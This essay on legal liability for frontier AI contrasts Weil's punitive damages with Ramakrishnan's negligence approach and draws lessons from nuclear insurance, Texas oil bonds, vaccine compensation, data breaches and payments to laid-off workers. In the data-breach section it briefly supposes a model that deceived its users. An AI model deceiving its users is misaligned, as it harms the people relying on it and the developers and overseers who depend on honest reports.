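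The economist Robin Hanson proposed a more mechanical version to leave judges and juries less discretion. The award would grow with the number of items a case matched on a list of ways AI could kill everyone. Weil thinks such a list would be arbitrary, since the items matter to different degrees and many don't have a yes-or-no answer. He is open to legislators setting a formula by statute if someone finds one whose inputs are easier to estimate than those in his own.

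### Constitutional limits

Two legal rules make it hard to use punitive damages this way. American courts normally award them only against defendants who acted with malice or recklessness, which is hard to prove against a developer that followed normal practice. The due process clause of the US Constitution also limits the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages. That ratio is 200 to 1 in the drug trial and 100 to 1 in the $10 trillion example.

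Weil thinks the recklessness rule makes little sense if the purpose of punitive damages is to deter people whom compensation alone would not deter. State courts or legislatures could drop the rule, but he doesn't count on the courts to do so. The economists Polinsky and Shavell made a similar argument decades ago, and judges have not followed it.

He points out that some constitutional precedents support punitive damages at high multiples of compensation, and that a statute announcing the rule in advance would give companies fair warning, which is much of what the Supreme Court cares about. This answers the objection that a company had no notice, but it is less clear that it answers the objection that the award is too large. If the courts capped punitive damages at ten times compensation, a $50 million accident could add only $500 million, a tenth of what the formula requires.

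Some harms would never reach a jury. Nobody could sue over election interference by AI systems. If one company published a model's weights and its rivals rushed out careless products to keep up, the victims of those products couldn't sue the first company. Governments that build their own systems usually can't be made to pay damages.

### The case for negligence

The law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan replies to Weil at length in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He thinks that courts should rely mainly on negligence and that no form of liability is enough.

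His main objection to strict liability is that a developer would pay for all the harm its system does while collecting only part of the benefit. Suppose a diagnostic chatbot earns $20 million a year, saves patients another $200 million by catching illnesses early, and does $50 million of harm through wrong advice that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. Under strict liability the developer loses $30 million a year and shuts the chatbot down, which leaves society $170 million a year worse off. Under negligence the developer would not be liable for that harm, so it would keep the chatbot running.

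Weil answers that the government should subsidise the benefits, as it already does for some research. Ramakrishnan thinks this overlooks how developers make decisions. Developers also choose how a model responds to particular questions, such as what dose of a common medicine is dangerous. If a developer must pay whenever someone uses the answer to hurt himself, it will make the model refuse, and thousands of people with good reasons to ask will get no help. A general subsidy doesn't change that, because the developer can take the money and still have the model refuse.

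The objection to strict liability for everything a chatbot does is strong, but Weil could limit his rule to dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan doubts that this would work. Courts have usually refused to apply strict liability to people who sell dangerous things, as opposed to those who use them. An activity also becomes harder to call abnormal as more companies take it up. And it is hard to say which capabilities count. A model that can attack a power grid by itself probably does, but it is less clear whether one that finds flaws in complicated software does, or one that finds flaws in simple software. Ramakrishnan thinks the only sensible way to draw the line is to weigh the risk against the reasons for taking it, which negligence law already does.

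The argument is convincing for hacking, because the same skill lets defenders find and repair security flaws. It is weaker for pathogens, since few members of the public would lose much if a chatbot couldn't design one.

### Whether negligence reaches the decision to release

Weil's case against negligence rests partly on his claim that courts ask only how carefully a company acted, not whether it should have acted at all. Ramakrishnan says this is wrong. In a 2014 case against the drug company Wyeth, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also looked for an AI developer that had defended itself by saying nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous behaviour, and found none. Developers instead say they took reasonable precautions. He thinks claiming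 that nobody could have predicted or prevented the behaviour would invite punitive damages.

So negligence law can sometimes apply to the decision to release a product. But a drug that is too harmful for anyone to take is an easy case. A model with a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster and 100 million satisfied users is a much harder one, and it isn't obvious that a jury would call its release unreasonable.

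Ramakrishnan wants courts to fix two problems with negligence law. First, it mostly ignores purely financial and emotional losses, so a customer defrauded by a badly tested AI sales agent may have no claim. He would require developers to take care not to release systems that do things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. The second problem is the cost of proving carelessness. He thinks that if a chatbot urges a teenager to kill himself, that should be enough for the family to reach a jury, without expert evidence about the company's testing.

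Ramakrishnan also relies on Shavell's finding that negligence gives a company more reason to take care when a disaster would bankrupt it. In his example, a developer with less than $1 trillion chooses between a release that carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage and a more profitable one that carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it has a reason to choose the safer release only under negligence, where that choice might persuade a jury that it was careful. Ramakrishnan adds that the company's lawyers could then argue internally for more testing as a protection against bankruptcy, an argument they would lose under strict liability.

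This argument works against plain strict liability, but less well against Weil's full scheme. Under it, the expected punitive damages would be $10 billion for the safer release and $50 billion for the other, provided there were enough near-miss cases in which to collect them.

### Reasons not to look

Both kinds of liability can discourage a company from learning how dangerous its product is. Suppose a developer suspects that its chatbot worsens delusions in some users. If it pays for a study and finds 500 cases, the study will be evidence in 500 lawsuits that the company knew. If it doesn't, most of the families may never connect the harm to the chatbot. A company can point to its research as proof that it was careful, but Ramakrishnan thinks the incentive to stay ignorant is often stronger. Regulators require tests for many other products, but mostly not for AI.

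Liability can also affect how a company releases a model. If criminals use a model through the developer's servers, logs may link it to the attack, but if the developer has published the weights, victims will struggle to prove which model the criminals used. The more dangerous kind of release is therefore harder to sue over. Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability makes this worse, because under negligence a jury can at least hold the reckless choice to publish the weights against the developer.

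He finds this especially worrying for AI because governments and the public depend on the developers themselves to identify the risks. Weil's proposal would seem to give developers more reason to conceal accidents. A developer that faces $50 million in damages for an accident already has some reason to keep quiet about it, and the possibility of an additional $5 billion penalty would give it a much stronger one.

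### Gambling for resurrection

A very large lawsuit can also make a company more reckless while it waits for the verdict. Economists call this gambling for resurrection.

Suppose a developer with $100 billion has caused a disaster and expects a court to award $150 billion against it in two years. It could rush out a new system that has a 20% chance of earning $100 billion and an 80% chance of losing $40 billion. On average this loses $12 billion, before counting any harm to the public. But if the owners do nothing, the court will take everything the company has. If they gamble and win, the company will have $200 billion, pay the $150 billion and keep $50 billion. A 20% chance of that is worth $10 billion to them. A second disaster would cost them nothing more, because they were already going to lose the whole company.

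Ramakrishnan thinks negligence reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The developer has some chance of winning the first case and wouldn't want the jury to see it behaving recklessly in the meantime. Still, he thinks a frontier developer in financial trouble might race even faster towards superhuman AI. Weil's punitive damages could also put a developer in financial trouble after a few accidents, without any disaster.

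### Four remedies, and a change of mind

Ramakrishnan suggests four laws that might help:

- A developer that harms someone would pay extra damages if it had failed to discover and disclose the incident.
- It would also pay extra if it hadn't hired competent independent experts to investigate that kind of risk.
- After a catastrophe, its directors and officers would be personally liable if the company hadn't hired such experts.
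- The company, its directors and its officers could all face penalties after a catastrophe if it had skipped a precaution that a comparable developer used and that might have prevented the harm.

He considers these worth studying but doubts, without assessing them individually, that they could outweigh the incentives that liability creates, particularly when the possible harm is larger than the company. The first two apply only after a victim has sued and won, so a developer that hides an incident well enough never pays the penalty for hiding it. Personal liability is more promising, because directors who expect their company to fail still have their own money to lose, but no director could pay for more than a tiny part of a catastrophe.

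He concludes that the law must require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and must give independent experts or officials the power to check that they do so before anyone is hurt. He would keep liability as a backstop, in case the industry captures its regulators or the regulators lack expertise. Weil usually objects to regulation on the grounds that officials don't know how to make AI safe. That is a good argument against detailed safety rules, but it is much weaker against requiring developers to run tests and share the results, which officials can enforce without that knowledge.

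van der Merwe and colleagues, with Ramakrishnan among them, had already written in May 2024 that they would probably choose regulation over liability if they had to pick one. Weil wrote his case for making liability the centrepiece as a reply to them. But that September Ramakrishnan published an article in the *Wall Street Journal* under the headline "Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI". He argued there that detailed regulation might be premature, because people understood little about AI safety and highly dangerous capabilities hadn't yet appeared.

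In a 2026 footnote, Ramakrishnan explained why he no longer thinks so. He writes that people still understand little about AI safety, but that the dangerous capabilities are now emerging. His examples include OpenAI's reports on biological weapons. In February 2025 the company said its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and in June 2026 it reported that one of them had reached that point.

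## The record of liability and insurance in other hazardous industries

Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree partly about how companies behave when they could cause more harm than they could pay for. Frontier AI is too new to settle the question, but reactor owners, oil drillers, vaccine makers and companies that store personal data have faced versions of the same problem for decades. The evidence varies a lot in quality. A change to the rules for Texas oil drillers came close to an experiment, while the American nuclear scheme has paid for only one well-known accident.

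### Nuclear power

The Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957, made it possible for private companies to build reactors without risking everything they owned. NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives the figures as of July 2025. After an accident, the scheme works like this:

1. The reactor owner's insurance pays, whoever was at fault. Victims don't have to work out whether the designer, a supplier or the operator made the mistake, and in a serious accident the owner gives up most of its legal defences. Lawyers call this exclusive liability.
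2. The first $500 million comes from private insurance, which the owner must buy for each site. One pool of American insurers sells all of it, for an average of about $1.5 million a site per year.
3. If the damage is greater, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. That adds about $15 billion. The owners pay nothing towards this layer until an accident happens, so the Congressional Research Service (2025) describes it as self-insurance by the industry.
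4. If a court decides that this may still be too little, each owner can owe up to 5% more, or about $7.9 million per reactor. That adds another $750 million.
5. The total is a little over $16 billion. Above that, the owners owe nothing, and Congress has to decide whether taxpayers will provide further relief.

The best-known test came in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Insurance adjusters were ready to pay by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. They advanced money for living expenses and asked families to return what they didn't spend, which some did. The insurers also covered lost wages for more than 600 people and families, and later settled a class action over economic losses. The last lawsuit ended in 2003, and the total came to about $71 million.

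The payments after the Three Mile Island accident succeeded as compensation. But they came to $71 million, about half of the private insurance available at the time, so they never drew on the shared layer of coverage that reactor owners fund jointly. That layer now makes up more than 90% of the money available, and nobody knows how smoothly the owners of 95 reactors would pay $15 billion.

The 2011 Fukushima accident shows how far the costs of a worse accident could exceed the cap. In 2023 the Japanese government estimated the total cost at 23.4 trillion yen. About 8 trillion of that is for dismantling the wrecked reactors, which Price-Anderson wouldn't cover. The remaining 15.4 trillion yen, for compensation, decontamination and storing contaminated soil, is roughly $100 billion at 150 yen to the dollar, about six times what Price-Anderson would pay.

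Japanese law made the operator, Tokyo Electric Power, liable without limit and regardless of fault, which is close to what Weil wants for AI developers, apart from his punitive damages. But the law required only 120 billion yen of insurance per site, less than 1% of the eventual off-site bill. The company couldn't pay victims in full without the state, so the government advanced the money and took control of the company. Other nuclear utilities are helping to pay through levies.

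Liability doesn't seem to have made the company especially careful either. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research on how Japan governed nuclear power before the accident, which found that formal compliance hid a habit of "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Shavell's model predicts this for a company that could lose far less than the harm it might cause. This is only one company in one country, though, and Japan's regulators also overlooked the danger.

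### Copying the nuclear scheme for AI

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues that lawmakers should adapt the American scheme for frontier AI. Developers would be strictly and exclusively liable for "critical AI occurrences", which are events that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have. A law might define these events by the size of the loss, how the system failed, or whether they involved weapons of mass destruction or hit critical infrastructure. Developers would have to carry insurance for them, and the law would cap developers' liability.

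Weil objects most to the cap, because it removes liability for the largest losses. Trout answers that bankruptcy already caps liability. If a developer has $100 billion, a $200 billion cap with compulsory insurance puts more at stake than unlimited liability would. Trout also thinks a cap much above $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful.

The first point is right, but the second is doubtful because, in the earlier example of a $500 million precaution, a developer with $200 billion at stake would still decline it and one with more than $500 billion at stake would accept it. And if higher liability did lead developers to build fewer dangerous models, many people would consider that a success.

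Trout's other main argument is that nuclear insurers work to prevent accidents. Nuclear accidents are too rare for past claims to be a good guide to the risk, so insurers study how one might happen and send engineers to inspect plants. They can afford to do this because one pool sells all the liability cover. Ordinary insurers compete, so an insurer that pays for safety research also helps its rivals, and one that presses its customers about safety may lose them.

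Nuclear plant owners also monitor one another. Those that belong to the industry's mutual property insurer must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practices. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute went to the utility's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

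This is probably the strongest evidence that a scheme like Price-Anderson can make an industry safer, since each owner could owe up to $158 million per reactor for an accident at someone else's plant. But the industry didn't found the institute until 1979, after Three Mile Island, when the act had been in force for 22 years and owners had shared liability for some of that time. It seems to have taken an accident and the fear of tougher regulation to make them police each other. Trout accepts that a constant threat of regulation helped make this work, and doesn't think insurance can replace regulation.

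The nuclear industry's numbers also fit AI poorly. The American pool has 95 reactors, but there are only about five frontier developers, so each would have to promise $3 billion to match the shared layer, or $20 billion to cover the off-site costs of another Fukushima. They might have to find that money just as governments were shutting down their products. After almost 70 years, nuclear insurers sell only $500 million of cover per site, 1/400 of Trout's $200 billion. Most of the difference would have to come from developers or taxpayers, and Trout does envisage the government backing the risks that insurers can't take.

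The nuclear industry's treatment of theft and sabotage would carry over well to AI. Nuclear cover includes accidents caused by either, and Kierans and colleagues point out that operators remain liable for what intruders do if security was inadequate. They think AI companies should likewise be liable when others misuse their systems. That would close one of the gaps in American law that worry Weil, where a developer escapes liability because a criminal did the damage.

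### Oil wells in Texas

Texas has thousands of oil and gas producers, and between 1996 and 2002 four in five had annual revenue of about $1 million or less. When a well runs dry, its owner is supposed to plug it with cement so that oil, gas and salty water don't leak into the soil and groundwater. A small company could instead take the revenue, go bankrupt and leave the well to the state.

In June 2001 the state legislature passed a law that made every producer post a bond. Under a bond, which works much like insurance, a financial company charges the producer a premium and promises to pay the state if the producer doesn't clean up. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that premiums depended on the producer's safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage. The riskiest producers therefore faced the highest premiums, if they could get a bond at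 all.

*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) compares companies that became subject to the state's bond requirement at different times. Every producer must renew its licence once a year, in a month that the regulator assigns and the company can't change. From March 2002, producers needed a bond to renew, so for the next 12 months some companies had to have one while similar companies didn't yet. A change in the oil price would have affected both groups at once, so comparing them helps separate the effect of the bond requirement from that of the oil price.

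Many small producers left the industry. The table shows the share of producers that left in each March-to-February year, using figures from Boomhower's *Online Appendix*.

| Size of producer | Year before the rule | Year the rule came in | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
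| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

Most oil production continued because larger companies with better environmental records took over many of the leases. Nearly 16% of the leases run by the smallest 60% of producers changed hands that year, compared with 9% in the years around it. The small producers who remained cut their output by about 5%. Some of the lost output was high-cost production that may have done more harm than good.

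Environmental outcomes improved substantially. The number of unplugged wells abandoned by producers going out of business fell from about 16 a month to about three, a 65% drop after adjusting for the number of leases. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 25%. Blowouts, in which oil or gas bursts uncontrolled from a well, fell by 69% per active drilling rig, or by 51% when Boomhower used neighbouring Louisiana as a comparison. The blowout figures are the least certain, because he had only statewide counts and couldn't match blowouts to individual producers.

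This is the best evidence from any of these industries that requiring companies to carry insurance makes them safer. It supports three predictions of Shavell's model: companies that can't pay for the harm they cause take too little care, some of them shouldn't be in business, and compulsory insurance works only up to the amount covered.

Texas set that amount far too low. Under the new rule a company with up to ten wells could post a $25,000 bond, while the state estimated a cost of $303 million for 6,000 abandoned wells, or about $50,000 each. According to the Pulitzer Center (2021), bonds covered only a sixth of the state's cleanup costs in 2015. *Managing Environmental Liability* compared bonds with average plugging costs in 13 states and found the bonds too small in 11. In 2019 the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that 84% of the bonds it could link to wells on federal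 land were probably too low to pay for cleaning up all the wells they covered.

By April 2026, Texas had more than 12,000 orphaned wells, 37% more than a year earlier (Oil & Gas Watch, 2026). In May 2025, legislators had already passed a bill requiring companies to plug wells that had been inactive for at least 15 years (Texas Tribune, 2025). Bonds had made each company more careful than it would otherwise have been, but the state still had to require plugging directly.

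Texas drillers are only loosely comparable to frontier AI developers, because insurers had long records on the drillers and the cost of plugging a well is easy to find out. A closer match would be the many small businesses that will run AI agents to handle other people's money, medical records or machinery. They have few assets and will have frequent accidents, and insurers could learn which ones are careless. The Texas evidence suggests that requiring them to carry insurance would push the worst ones out quickly, provided the coverage was close to the harm they could do.

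### Moving the danger to smaller companies

ProPublica reports that big companies usually run American oil wells during their best years and, as the field declines, sell them to a string of ever smaller companies, the last of which go bankrupt. This can happen without the original company cheating anyone, as long as it sells to a company with less to lose.

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for signs across the American economy that large companies were avoiding liability by handing dangerous tasks to small ones. They studied harms such as cancers from workplace chemicals, which appear decades after exposure and lead to very large claims. By the time the workers fall ill, the small company will have closed or will have almost nothing to pay them with.

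Ringleb and Wiggins studied the entry of small firms between 1967 and 1980. They argue that changes to liability rules in the early 1970s strengthened the incentive to shed risky work. Small companies formed faster in hazardous industries than the general trend would predict. Stronger liability had apparently moved some of the danger to companies that liability couldn't reach.

Hansmann and Kraakman, in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), accepted Ringleb and Wiggins's finding but noted that the study didn't report how many of the new firms were subsidiaries of larger ones. Ringleb and Wiggins concluded that lawsuits might be a poor way to control hazardous industry, while Hansmann and Kraakman blamed the rule that shareholders don't have to pay a company's debts. That rule gives companies a reason to leave hazardous work to separate firms. After the *Exxon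 Valdez* oil spill in 1989, for instance, Shell announced plans to have independent contractors carry its crude oil. Owners can also close a company and take out what is left. State laws generally let victims pursue the owners for only three to five years afterwards, which is too short for someone whose cancer takes 20 years to appear.

The study's evidence is only suggestive. Small firms might have entered risky industries for other reasons, and greater liability can attract new firms even when every firm can pay, by changing prices and competition. But later evidence on subsidiaries supports the same conclusion. After a US Supreme Court ruling gave some parent companies more protection from their subsidiaries' debts, those subsidiaries increased their toxic emissions by 5–9%, mostly by spending less on pollution control.

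For AI, the risk that a liable company cannot pay is greatest after a model leaves its developer. Training a frontier model takes too much money and computing power for a shell company with $50,000 in the bank, but a small company can fine-tune one, remove its safeguards, or run it in a hospital or a power plant. The Future of Life Institute criticizes contracts in which developers pass liability to the businesses that build on their models. These contracts would shift risk away from developers, as Shell shifted risk by using contractors. A law that holds the developer liable whatever its contracts say, as Price-Anderson in effect does for reactor owners, would remove most of the benefit of passing on the risk.

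### Vaccines

The worry with reactors and oil wells is that companies pay too little, but American vaccine makers faced the opposite problem in the 1980s. Parents sued them, believing that the whooping cough vaccine, given in a combined shot called DTP, had caused lasting brain damage in their children. According to the US Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v Wyeth* (2011), families filed only nine lawsuits between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market, and the third estimated that it might owe 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine.

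Later studies cast serious doubt on whether the vaccine caused such damage. Even a vaccine that injures a few children protects many others, including some who never received it. The manufacturer collects only a few dollars a dose, but under ordinary liability it would owe the full lifetime costs of every child the vaccine injured. This was a real example of the problem behind Ramakrishnan's objection to strict liability.

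In 1986 Congress replaced most lawsuits over childhood vaccine injuries with a compensation fund. Vaccine buyers finance it through an excise tax of 75 cents for each disease a dose prevents, so the tax on a shot against measles, mumps and rubella is $2.25. An injured person files a claim against the government instead of the manufacturer. If the injury is on an official list and appeared within a set time after the shot, officials presume that the vaccine caused it unless they can find another cause. The fund pays medical and care costs, lost earnings and up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. It usually pays the claimant's lawyer, even if a reasonable claim fails. Since 1988 it has paid out more than $5 billion, and the remaining manufacturers have continued to make vaccines.

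The tax does not make vaccines safer by itself, because a careful manufacturer pays the same 75 cents as a careless one, just as the factory in the first section paid the same premium with or without its filter. Safety depends on the Food and Drug Administration, which approves each vaccine before it is sold and inspects the factories, and on the doctors and companies who must report suspected injuries afterwards. Congress could remove much of the threat of lawsuits because regulators were already checking the vaccines.

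A fund like this could suit AI that gives medical advice, if lawsuits drove useful products off the market. Some of the conditions hold, since the benefits reach many people and the injuries are scattered. But listing the covered injuries would be difficult. A vaccine produces a few known reactions within days or weeks, while bad advice can cause or worsen almost any illness, often one the patient already had. Tran's doubt about using public money for products that aren't clearly a public good also applies to many chatbots. There is no sign so far that developers would leave the market, as the two vaccine makers did. If a fund replaced lawsuits before the products required approval, developers would face very little pressure to make them safe.

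### Data breaches

Cybersecurity is in some ways the closest precedent, because software changes quickly and attackers adapt to new defences. Companies that lose customers' data can face lawsuits, and many buy insurance that pays for investigating the breach, notifying customers, defending lawsuits and sometimes paying ransoms. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), the legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff argue that neither lawsuits nor insurance did much to make companies more secure, and on that basis they warn against relying on the same tools for AI.

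Liability for data breaches was weak from the start, because victims struggle to prove what harm a breach caused them. If thieves take a woman's details from a shop, a hotel and a hospital, and someone opens a credit card in her name a year later, she can't tell which company's failure was to blame. If nobody has misused her details yet, an American federal court might not hear her case.

The threat of lawsuits also made companies' responses to attacks worse. Schwarcz, Wolff and the cybersecurity researcher Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people who deal with breaches, including lawyers, investigators and insurers, for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2022). Companies often put a lawyer in charge of the investigation because American law may then keep the findings confidential. To protect that confidentiality, lawyers told investigators not to recommend improvements, restricted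 who inside the company could see the results, and sometimes asked investigators not to write a report. As a result, the company's security staff could lack information they needed to prevent another attack.

Insurers encouraged this by referring their customers to such lawyers. The practice hurt insurers too, because they lost the information they needed to tell safe customers from careless ones. Trout lists other failures that sceptics have found among insurers generally, including underpricing policies to win customers and rewarding companies for ticking boxes. In cyber insurance, a company might get a policy by filling in a questionnaire.

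The record includes some successes. Many insurers began refusing to cover companies unless staff needed more than a password to log in remotely. This was an improvement, but insurers demanded it only after paying for heavy losses from ransomware attacks around 2020, and security experts had recommended this basic precaution for years.

These findings give some support to Ramakrishnan's argument, based mainly on incentives, that liability gives companies reasons not to look for problems. Breach investigations show companies acting on those incentives. The same could happen after an AI accident. A developer whose model deceived its users would have a legal reason to keep its engineers' explanation out of writing, although other developers would need that explanation most. The remedy is a duty to investigate and report whether or not anyone sues. Kierans and colleagues draw a similar lesson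 from cybersecurity, where good practice includes continuous monitoring, coordinated disclosure of flaws, and a duty to repair them.

Liability suits AI better than data breaches in one respect. Most people whose passwords are stolen lose little and don't bother to sue, while a business hurt by a model that shut down a port would have large losses and good lawyers. Insurers of frontier developers would also have only a handful of customers, so they could inspect each one closely. But they would have even less experience to work from than cyber insurers did.

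### The power to keep companies out

In the nuclear, oil and vaccine cases, the government could stop a company from operating. Nobody can run a reactor without a licence from the NRC. The NRC also administers the limit on reactor owners' liability (Congressional Research Service, 2018). Texas could make drillers buy bonds because it could refuse to renew their licences. Vaccine makers need approval for every product. Liability and insurance achieved least among companies that store personal data, most of which need no such permission.

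This makes the nuclear precedent hard to interpret. Kierans and colleagues suggest that Price-Anderson shows how a liability cap can encourage companies to adopt strict safety standards voluntarily, and that something similar might work for AI developers. But reactor owners had no choice about safety standards, because the cap came with licensing, inspections and possible shutdown orders. No country has run a large nuclear industry on liability and insurance alone, so nobody can say how much of the industry's safety record is due to insurers.

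In the nuclear and oil cases, the money set aside was also too small to cover the worst harm. The American nuclear pool would cover about a sixth of Fukushima's off-site costs, and bonds covered a sixth of Texas's costs for cleaning up abandoned wells in 2015. A shortfall of that size is costly but manageable for abandoned wells, while a pool the size of the nuclear one would cover 1.6% of the cost of a $1 trillion AI disaster.

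To work, Trout's proposal would need a similar power. A developer that can't pay for a catastrophe has little reason to buy insurance against one, so someone would have to check that it is insured and stop it from releasing models if it isn't. Texas did this to thousands of small oil companies through an annual renewal form. An official overseeing a frontier developer would have to decide how much coverage is enough for a model that nobody has used yet, which takes much of the same knowledge as deciding whether the model is safe to release.

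## The record of compensating people who lose from economic change

A frontier developer may never have enough money to pay for a catastrophe, but a government can usually compensate a worker who loses her job. Job loss is therefore the standard example of an AI harm that society can allow and then compensate. Governments could also compensate workers during decades of factory closures and foreign competition, and economists have measured how much of those workers' losses government payments covered.

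### What a lost job costs

In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1992; final journal version 1993) followed Pennsylvania workers from 1974 to 1986, using the quarterly wage reports that employers file for unemployment insurance. They studied people who had worked for the same employer for at least six years and then left a firm whose workforce had shrunk by more than 30%, so few of them can have quit by choice or been fired for poor work. The economists compared them with similar workers who kept their jobs.

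Earnings began to fall about three years before the workers left, partly because employers laid them off temporarily more often. Six years after they left, they were earning about $1,500 a quarter less than expected, a loss equal to 25% of their old pay. The gap had barely narrowed since the third year. Factory workers who found jobs outside manufacturing lost 38%, and even those who found a new job in the same narrow industry lost 20%. Workers who left healthy firms mostly caught up within three to five years.

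Pennsylvania's severe recession in the early 1980s made the losses worse, though probably not by much. Jacobson and his co-authors estimated that the long-term losses would have been only 30% smaller if the whole state had done as well as Philadelphia. They left out anyone who went a full calendar year without earnings, so the 25% figure doesn't include people who stopped working for good.

*Sources of displaced workers' long-term earnings losses* (Woodbury and colleagues, 2020) found that workers who lost their jobs in the Great Recession lost income mainly because their new jobs paid less per hour. The Chicago Fed's *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?* points out that unemployment benefits leave most of this loss uncovered because they stop when someone finds work. The Hamilton Project, an economic policy group in Washington, estimates that a typical long-serving worker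 who is displaced loses about $220,000 in total by retirement.

Some of the loss is not financial. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, matched the Pennsylvania wage records to death records up to 2006. Among men who had held stable jobs, death rates in the year after a mass layoff were 50–100% higher than expected. If three in 1,000 such men would otherwise have died that year, the layoff added 1.5 to three deaths. Twenty years later, their death rates were still 10–15% higher. If the increase lasted for life, a man who lost his job at 40 would lose one to one and a half years of life expectancy.

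Laid-off workers might have died at higher rates because firms laid off their least healthy workers. To check, Sullivan and von Wachter looked at the whole workforce of each shrinking firm, including the people who stayed, and deaths rose there too. A Swedish study found extra deaths for up to four years after a plant closed, while a Finnish study found none. European workers often have health insurance whether or not they have a job, and many lose less pay after a layoff than American workers do, so the number of extra deaths probably depends partly on what the state provides.

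Lower average earnings could account for 50–75% of the long-run rise in deaths, judging by the usual relationship between earnings and death rates. If the link is causal, replacing a worker's lost income quickly might save his life, while paying his family later would only compensate them for his death.

### Chinese imports and the transfers that followed

Between 1990 and 2007, Chinese goods put many American factories out of business. *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) divides the country into 722 local labour markets and compares those whose industries faced a lot of Chinese competition with those that faced little. Imports might also rise because local factories were failing for other reasons, so the paper uses the growth of Chinese exports to eight other countries to predict how much competition each American area would face.

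They also measured how much government support rose in the exposed areas. The table shows the changes for each extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade.

| Yearly amount | Change |
|---|---|
| Wages, per working-age adult | −$549 |
| All government transfers, per resident | +$58 |
| Medical benefits | +$18 |
| Retirement benefits | +$10 |
| Disability benefits | +$8 |
| Welfare and food assistance | +$7 |
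| Education and training assistance | +$4 |
| Unemployment benefits | +$3 |
| Trade Adjustment Assistance | +$0.23 |

The wage figure is per working-age adult and the transfers are per resident, so they aren't directly comparable. If two in three residents were of working age, $58 per resident would be just under $90 per working-age adult, or about a sixth of the lost wages, even if none of it had gone to retirees or hospitals. In survey data, cash from social security and welfare rose by only $17 per working-age adult, or 3% of the lost wages.

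"The China Syndrome", a 2013 study of how Chinese imports affected local areas of the United States, found that each additional $1,000 of imports per worker over a decade raised government transfers by about $58 per person. Trade Adjustment Assistance, the programme Congress created for people who lose their jobs to imports, contributed 23 cents of that. About one in ten of the people who lost work ended up on disability insurance, which supports people who can't work and does little to help them return. Many of those who lost income had never worked in a factory. Wages outside manufacturing fell by about 0.8%, as laid-off workers competed for other jobs and had less to spend in local shops.

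Critics think these estimates are too large. AEI, a free-market think tank, published a review arguing that the effect tends to shrink by more than half once researchers fix problems in the original method. This matters more for counting lost jobs than for judging compensation. If the losses were half as large, the transfers they caused would probably be smaller too, and most of the loss would still have gone uncompensated.

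Growth in Chinese competition levelled off around 2010, but *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) found that exposed areas still had lower incomes and employment rates in 2019.

*Places versus people*, a later study by Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025), complicates this by using census records to follow individual workers from 2000 to 2019. By 2019, the exposed areas had more than replaced their lost factory jobs, mostly with lower-paid work in health care, schools, shops and restaurants. But the new jobs went largely to young adults who had been children when China joined the World Trade Organization, and to immigrants taking their first American job. On average, the original factory workers did not recover, and they became less likely to move away than similar workers elsewhere.

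Suppose a town loses 100 factory jobs and 15 years later has 110 new ones in clinics and schools. Most of the 100 people who lost their jobs may be retired or earning less than before. A government that looked only at the total number of jobs in the town could conclude that nobody needed compensation any more.

### What the aid programmes achieved

Trade Adjustment Assistance, which dates from 1974, was a small program, but its recipients seem to have benefited. Laid-off workers petitioned the Labor Department, where an investigator decided whether imports or offshoring had caused the layoff. Approved workers could get training worth about $10,000 a year for two years, and about $15,000 a year in extended unemployment benefits while they trained.

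The effect of this aid is hard to measure because workers who sign up for retraining differ from those who don't. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, got around the problem by using the fact that some investigators approved more petitions than others and cases were assigned to them nearly at random. If two similar plants lay off workers and only one plant's petition reaches a lenient investigator, any later difference in the workers' earnings is probably due to the aid.

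Hyman tracked about 300,000 workers. Those who took the aid gave up about $10,000 in earnings while they trained, but after ten years they had earned about $50,000 more in total than comparable workers. About a third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from working more. In the hardest-hit areas, they were much more likely to move elsewhere or change industry. But the yearly gain had disappeared by the tenth year. Hyman suspects the skills went out of date, since most courses were short and vocational.

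A worker who used both benefits for two years cost the government about $50,000, roughly what she gained in earnings. Hyman estimates a yearly return of between zero and 9.1% on the spending, and thinks that is low. The gain is about a quarter of the Hamilton Project's $220,000 figure, although the two figures describe different groups of workers. Chicago Fed researchers took a similar view of retraining in general, judging the budgets too small to make up much of the long-term loss.

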